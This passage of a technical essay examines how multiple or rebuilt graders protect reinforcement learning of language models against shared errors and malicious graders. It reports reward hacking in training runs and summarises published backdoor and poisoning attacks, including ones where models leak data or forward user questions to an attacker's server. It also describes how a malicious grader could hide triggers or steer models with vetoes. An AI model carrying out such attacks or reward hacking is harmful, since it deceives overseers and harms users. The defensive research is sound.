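Errors that the graders share are most likely to spread when the model can easily reach and repeat them, and a lenient judge has more errors of this kind than a set of tests. Their initial rate does not reliably predict whether they will spread, so a developer has to check during the run whether they are becoming more common.

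### What to log during a run

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, even if it includes every prompt, response, verdict and update, because the record would look the same if the accepted responses were all correct. Afrin and Shihab prove a similar result for groups of judges, whose scores cannot reveal an error that they all share. Detecting these errors therefore requires some information from outside the reward.

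A useful log would include the following.

1. The same records as in the comparison before training, plus the reward that the combination rule produced. Plot each version's acceptance rate and the share of split verdicts over time. If split verdicts become rarer while the reward rises, the model may be writing clearer answers, or it may have found an error that all the graders share.
2. The share of wrong responses in a random sample of those that every version accepted. A person should check them, or a strong grader that has no part in the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps with a stronger judge from a different model family. If 4% of accepted responses are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 98% chance of containing at least one.
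3. The same share for questions that the model has only just begun to pass. This is where Mahmoud's team saw the increase, and it shows what training is currently teaching.
4. The questions on which only one response in the group passed. A false accept there gets the largest possible advantage, so these responses should be among the first that somebody reads.
5. The most common openings of accepted responses, their lengths, and the number that are empty. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the outputs had turned into the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted.
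6. Accuracy on a fixed set of new questions, according to a grader that the training never uses.

For rubric rewards, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write responses, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same responses without the rubric. This difference shrank as the responses improved and stopped shrinking at about the time their quality peaked.

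The developer can test these measures before the real run by planting a known fault in a copy of the grader and briefly training a model against it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment this way in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They planted known biases in a judge so that they could see when exploitation began, and tried an AI agent that looks for that point in the training logs.

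The developer should also decide in advance how large an increase in wrong responses accepted by the graders will stop the run. The graders then need repair, and training should resume from a checkpoint saved before the increase. Switching to a better grader partway through may not be enough. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on every tenth step, which largely rescued the runs that had stopped improving, but the "python" run still collapsed. Using the checker on every second step prevented that collapse, but the model kept writing "python".

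## When one of the graders may be malicious

The error rates used so far describe graders written in good faith. An attacker who poisons a grader chooses when it errs. The grader can return correct verdicts for months, then a wrong one on the one kind of response the attacker cares about, and a second poisoned grader can return the same wrong verdict. Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way. A second implementation still helps against such a component, but the developer needs more versions than accidental errors would require. Some attacks also don't change the grader's code.

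### Who could tamper with a grader

Developers often buy or download training environments, which are packages of tasks, tools and graders. The supplier usually writes both the tasks and the grader, so they can put a trigger phrase in some tasks and add a line to the grader that rewards bad behaviour when the phrase appears. An insider can change the grader, the specification or the answer key after colleagues have reviewed them.

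A grader can also become malicious through a library it loads, without anyone editing the grader itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists hijacked maintainer accounts, malicious updates to legitimate packages, and packages whose names imitate popular ones. It compares these routes with the attack on XZ Utils, a compression library in which a trusted maintainer hid a backdoor that was discovered in 2024.

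*Malice in Agentland* (2026) tested attacks through poisoned fine-tuning data, base models that already contained a backdoor, and poisoned environments, and all of them worked. A small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time, and four guardrail models failed to detect or prevent it. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, which used agents that play Atari games, a backdoor in one software component survived full retraining of the model. A developer who finds a poisoned model therefore has to find the poisoned component before retraining.

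### Published attacks mostly leave the grader alone

Early attacks on reinforcement learning changed the rewards. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes two of them. TrojDRL inserted triggers into what an agent observed and modified its rewards to teach it a chosen misbehaviour. SleeperNets selected and altered states and rewards after an episode ended but before the model learned from them. A second grader could expose both attacks, but only if the developer compared its verdicts with the rewards used in the update. Comparing the two graders' outputs would miss SleeperNets, which changes the rewards after grading.

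Newer attacks do not need to alter rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a malicious simulator that plants a backdoor without changing or even observing rewards. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the attacker supplies a ready-made agent for the victim's agent to practise with. When this corrupted 3% of the data, the attack's success rate peaked above 90%.

*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on language models through their training questions. The poisoned prompts join a mathematics problem to a harmful request, with worked examples in which the model either answers both parts or refuses and stops. Because a model that refuses never reaches the mathematics, it gets no reward, and it has to comply and solve the problem to get full reward. The attack needed only 200 of these prompts, about 2% of the training data. With the trigger present, Qwen2.5-7B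 produced harmful output 67.1% of the time, compared with 15.6% after clean training. Its mathematics scores were just as good. A perfectly rebuilt grader would have returned the same verdicts as the original, because the mathematics was right.

The grader is also not at fault in an attack that Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. They first fine-tuned models on some examples in which the assistant forwards the user's question to an attacker's server. Afterwards, the models did this in at most 0.2% of responses. But the server returned good answers, so responses that used it earned more reward during ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B never called the server in the first 144 steps but called it on nearly every training question by step 300. The server could also insert advertising into its answers. On new questions,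 the rate at which Qwen mentioned one brand of 3D printer rose from 7% to 68%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement but still forwarded the questions.

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied training in which several parties share their models' responses and score them with the same honest reward function. One malicious participant in four submitted correct solutions with an irrelevant phrase in the reasoning. After about 40 rounds, the honest participants' models wrote the phrase in almost every response, because GRPO reinforces every word of a rewarded response equally.

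A short literature search found no study in which an attacker hid malicious code in a language model's grader. Egashira's "python" fault comes closest, but the researchers had no reason to hide it, so it is unclear how hard a poisoned grader would be to notice in practice.

### The Byzantine generals

The standard theory of components that send false information comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In the problem, several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. Some generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

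If one of three generals is a traitor, they cannot guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat if the commander told him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

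With four generals, each lieutenant can tell the other two what the commander told him and follow the majority of the three reports. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they see the same three reports and reach the same decision.

In general, withstanding $f$ traitors requires at least $3f+1$ generals. To see why, suppose that $3f$ generals could withstand $f$ traitors. Three generals could then each simulate $f of them. One traitor among the three would control only $f$ simulated generals, so the three could withstand one traitor, which is impossible.

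The limit holds only if traitors can misreport what others said. If the generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, the loyal ones can detect a commander who sends two different orders, and the problem can be solved for any number of traitors.

### Why a trusted trainer needs fewer versions

Each grader sends its verdict to the training program, which counts the verdicts, so the graders do not have to reach agreement among themselves. If the developer can trust that program, the requirement is easier to meet.

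Suppose that $f$ of $n$ versions are malicious and all the honest ones judge a response correctly. The majority is right if the $n-f$ honest versions outnumber the $f$ malicious ones:

$$n - f > f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge 2f+1$$

If $f$ of the $n$ versions are malicious, the developer needs only $n \ge f+1$ to be sure that at least one is honest.

| What the developer wants | Versions needed | With one liar | With two liars |
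|---|---|---|---|
| At least one honest version | $f+1$ | 2 | 3 |
| A correct majority, counted by a trusted program | $2f+1$ | 3 | 5 |
| Agreement among the versions themselves | $3f+1$ | 4 | 7 |

The first row is enough for back-to-back comparison, since one honest version can expose a false grade by disagreeing with it. The second row applies to voting.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built a file service that runs on $n$ computers, up to $f$ of which may be under an attacker's control. A user accepts a result once $f+1$ computers have returned it, because at least one of those must be honest. The system needs at least $3f+1$ computers because $f$ of them may never reply, so it has to proceed with only $n-f$ replies. The silent computers may be honest but slow, so up to $f$ of the replies may still be lies. The honest replies are certain to outnumber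 the lies only if $n-2f > f$, which means $n > 3f$.

A training program that runs its own graders can wait for every verdict up to a time limit. If a verdict is still missing at the limit, it is safer to withhold the response than to continue with the remaining graders. With three versions, if an honest one times out and the program continues with the other two, a single malicious version can produce a tie.

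Lamport and colleagues add that majority voting is reliable only if all the working processors receive the same input. A malicious program between the model and the graders could send the honest graders a cleaned-up copy of a response. To detect this, each grader can return a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the text it received, for the trainer to check against the original. Even if every grader receives the same input, that input may be wrong, for example because someone has tampered with the answer key.

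### Honest mistakes use up the same margin

The figure of $2f+1$ assumes that honest versions are never wrong. If $h$ of them misjudge a response, the liars can side with them, and the majority is right only if

$$n \ge 2(f+h)+1$$

Three versions can therefore withstand one liar or one honest mistake on a response, but withstanding both takes five. But even with five, if two honest versions share a fault, one liar's vote gives the wrong verdict a three-to-two majority. A blog post on Castro and Liskov's system, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), notes that under the larger bound, separately written versions help only while a bug affects no more than a third of them.

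The missile programs written by coding agents give an idea of how much a malicious grader can harm a majority vote. On the inputs affected by the circle mistake, a single program was wrong an estimated 37.5% of the time and a majority of three about 31%. If a malicious program replaces one of the three, the vote is wrong whenever either of the other two has the mistake, which happens about 61% of the time. With four honest programs and one malicious one, the vote is wrong about 48% of the time, which is still worse than using one honest program.

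### One liar in the vote

The shared-error model used for combining verdicts gives the effect on a more typical grader. If shared errors occur on 1% of wrong answers ($s$) and unshared errors on 1% of the rest ($r$), one honest grader accepts 1.99% of all wrong answers.

Now suppose that one of three voting graders is malicious and votes to accept every wrong answer. It needs one more vote, so the response earns a reward if either honest grader accepts it:

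$$s + (1-s)\left[1-(1-r)^2\right] = 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0199 \approx 0.0297$$

The malicious grader accepts or rejects each answer, whichever does more harm. The vote then accepts 2.97% of wrong answers, about 1.5 times the rate for one honest grader alone. The table also shows the effect on correct answers, using the earlier rates of shared and unshared false rejects.

| Rule | Wrong answers rewarded, all honest | With one liar | Correct answers refused, all honest | With one liar |
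|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 1.99% | up to 100% | 9.75% | up to 100% |
| Two, both must accept | 1.01% | 1.99% | 14.3% | up to 100% |
| Three, majority | 1.03% | 2.97% | 5.7% | 14.3% |
| Three, all must accept | 1.00% | 1.01% | 18.5% | up to 100% |
| Five, majority | 1.00% | 1.06% | 5.1% | 6.3% |

A majority vote of three graders is far better than a single malicious grader, because the malicious one can get a wrong response rewarded only if an honest grader also makes a mistake. But a mistake in just one honest grader is then enough. The other two graders would normally outvote a fault such as the loose tolerance for 10,001, but if one of them is malicious, it can vote with the faulty grader and get the wrong response rewarded.

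A grader that accepted every wrong answer would be easy to spot. A malicious author who knew the honest graders' faults could do the same damage with a grader that accepts only the wrong answers that at least one honest grader also accepts. With an error rate of 2.97%, it would look like an ordinary, rather lenient grader. Authors should therefore not see the code or verdicts of one another's graders, even after the graders are finished.

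### Steering a model with vetoes

If an answer passes only when every grader accepts it, a malicious grader can add almost no false accepts, but it can reject any correct answer. An attacker can use these rejections to teach the model a habit without ever rewarding a wrong answer.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for a task and four are correct. Two of the correct ones import a library that the attacker controls. With honest graders, each correct program has an advantage of +1. Now suppose the malicious grader rejects the two correct programs that don't use the library. Those two get −0.58, the same as the incorrect programs, and the two that use the library get +1.73. The rewarded programs all work, so a person who checks only those won't find the false rejections.

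The attacker can be much subtler than this. In the earlier simplified model of training, suppose that 1% of correct programs use the library at first. If the honest graders accept every correct program and the malicious one rejects 10% of those without the library, half of the correct programs will use it after about 46 rounds. An auditor might well mistake these rejections for ordinary errors.

Withholding split verdicts reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. In the group of eight, training would no longer discourage the two vetoed programs, but the two that use the library would still get +1.41. A majority vote of three mostly prevents vetoes, because an honest grader would also have to reject the answer, but it protects less against false accepts. A majority vote of five does fairly well against both, provided only one version is malicious. A developer with fewer than five versions should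 log which one casts each lone rejection, and look for anything the rejected correct answers have in common, such as a missing phrase or library.

### Earlier defences against planted code

Using separate versions to guard against sabotage is an idea nearly as old as the dispute over the missile experiment. In 1988 Mark Joseph, one of that experiment's critics, and Avizienis proposed a defence against computer viruses that combined N-version programming with a monitor to check whether a running program follows its expected sequence of steps. They wanted one mechanism to handle both accidental and deliberate faults. Their argument, like Avizienis's later one about planted faults, depends on the attacker failing to reach most of the versions.

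Compilers, which translate source code into executable programs, pose a harder problem. Ken Thompson showed in his Turing Award lecture that a subverted compiler can insert malicious code into the programs it translates, including new copies of itself. Wheeler (2009) explains in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that even a complete analysis of the source code will not find the malicious code, because it is not in the source.

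Wheeler's remedy needs a second compiler. In the simplest case, the developer uses this second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the resulting program to translate the same source code again. The first result may differ from the suspect executable, since two compilers produce different instructions for the same source. But it should behave as the source code requires, so the second result should be identical to the suspect executable. Wheeler proves that if the two match bit for bit and certain other assumptions hold, the executable corresponds to its source code. The second compiler may have bugs or even be malicious, as long as this does not affect the test.

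A rebuilt grader also needs to be free only of the original's malicious behavior, not of every fault. But matching verdicts are much weaker evidence than matching executables. A compiler's output contains millions of bits, any of which can reveal a difference, whereas a grader returns one bit per response, and a malicious one can behave well on every response in the comparison. Wheeler's test also cannot detect malicious instructions in the source code, so someone still has to read it. A developer can apply the method to graders by building each one from source on two unrelated systems and comparing the results. This would reveal tampering during the build, and the developer can look for tampering in the source by using the rebuilt grader and having someone read the code carefully.

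Castro and Liskov's file service shows the limits of making many copies of one program. Their bound assumes that the computers fail independently. They write that for this to hold against an attacker, each computer should run a different implementation and operating system, and have a different administrator and root password. They mention N-version programming as one way to get different implementations.

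*BASE* (Castro, Rodrigues and Liskov, 2003) later adapted the system so that its computers could run different existing file systems. The paper calls this "opportunistic N-version programming", since competing vendors have already paid for the versions. Code called a wrapper makes each product follow a common specification. A grader developer could treat existing answer checkers in the same way, but should write the wrappers separately. *BASE* used the same wrapper for different file systems, which saves work, but malicious code in that wrapper would affect all of them.

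BASE also regularly restarts each computer from a clean copy of its software, even if nobody suspects a problem. An attacker can then defeat the system only by controlling too many computers at the same time, rather than at different times over the system's life. A developer can likewise reload every grader from a verified copy at each training checkpoint.

### Hidden triggers

A comparison can expose a poisoned grader only if at least one of the compared responses contains the trigger. If a trigger occurs in a fraction $q$ of responses, the chance that $n$ random responses all lack it is $(1-q)^n$. A comparison of 10,000 responses will almost certainly include a trigger that occurs once in a thousand responses, but has a 37% chance of missing one that occurs once in ten thousand.

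A rare trigger is also less useful to the attacker, because it has to occur during training to affect what the model learns. Lai and colleagues therefore chose trigger phrases that were common in public training data. If the trigger is in the questions, its frequency depends on the tasks, so a comparison that uses enough of the real training questions will probably include it. A trigger in the model's own responses is more dangerous, because it can be rare at first and become common once the grader rewards it.

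The attacker can also make the malicious behavior depend on something other than the response. A grader might score normally until a certain date, until it runs on a machine with many graphics processors, or until the supplier delivers the next batch of tasks. A one-off comparison can't rule this out, however large it is.

Running both versions on every training response closes this gap. Poison that never fires during training does no harm. If it fires and rewards a response the honest version rejects, the two versions disagree. A training program that withholds the reward whenever they disagree therefore never rewards the model for the triggered behaviour. The protection fails only where the honest version makes the same mistake, and an attacker who knows of such a mistake can exploit it without poisoning a grader.

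Running a second answer checker takes little compute, but a large test suite may be too slow to run twice on every program. In that case, the developer can run the second version on a random 5% of responses. If the attack triggers on 100 responses, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The training program should choose the sample only after the first grader has returned its verdict, so that the grader cannot grade correctly only on the responses that will be checked. Since the unchecked responses will already have affected the model, the developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint after detecting an attack.

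Possible sabotage also changes how a developer should handle a disagreement between graders. If the developer sends the disputed response to the team whose grader was wrong, a malicious author on that team would learn which trigger had been found and could remove it as if it were a bug, leaving others in place. Someone outside that team should first save a copy of the code and read the part that produced the wrong verdict, to judge whether the error was deliberate. The error is probably an accident if it comes from a loose tolerance, but not if it comes from a line that checks the date before comparing two numbers.

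### Poison that reaches every version

An attacker who can change the specification does not need to modify any grader. One extra row in the list of boundary cases or one false answer from the coordinator is enough. Recording every change and its author helps, but someone who knows the purpose of the training still has to read the rules.

Shared sample responses are a less obvious way to corrupt both graders. If the samples include a wrong answer marked as correct, both teams will adjust their graders to accept it, and the graders will then agree and pass their tests. This is harder to do if the teams get different samples and two people separately check the verdicts on any samples the teams share.

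Two honestly written graders can also depend on the same compromised software. If both use one Python interpreter, malicious code in it could make both treat two unequal numbers as equal. In a mailing-list thread about Wheeler's dissertation, Gadi Evron (2009) wrote that the problem continues along the whole chain of trust until people take something on faith. Wheeler replied that it is reasonable to extend the word "compiler" to other components. Writing the second grader in another language and running it on another operating system removes the need to trust a shared interpreter, but people must still trust the hardware and the training program.

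Di Giandomenico, Masetti and Chiaradonna (2022), in *Redundancy-Based Intrusion Tolerance Approaches Moving from Classical Fault Tolerance Methods*, point out that an attacker can also cut off all the versions at once if they run in one place, and may gain access to all of them by deceiving one administrator if they share the same security rules. They describe the component that collects the results and chooses the output as critical. For graders, this is the part of the training program that combines the verdicts. It should be short enough for several people to read in full, and nobody who writes a grader should be able to change it.

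Each additional grader gives an attacker another place from which to steal information, because every grader sees the questions, the reference answers and the model's responses. Graders should therefore run without network access, which also stops them from receiving instructions after the comparison.

None of this helps if the authors collude, because two colluding authors can defeat a pair of graders or a majority vote among three. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker has corrupted any given author. If these events are independent, the chance that both authors in a pair are corrupt is 0.01%. But if there is also a 0.2% chance that the attacker controls something both authors depend on, such as their employer or the AI model that writes their code, the chance rises to about 0.21%, which is 21 times as high.

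Attacks in which the rewarded answer is correct need a different defence, because any accurate grader will accept it. Blagoev and colleagues had a language model examine the shared responses for suspicious content, which stopped all their attacks except one that made responses needlessly long. Lai and colleagues had less success with a general search for harmful behaviour. Their best automated auditor flagged 22 responses, only one of which was a call to the attacker's server. They thought a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have noticed these calls, and blocking the model's access to unknown servers would have stopped them.
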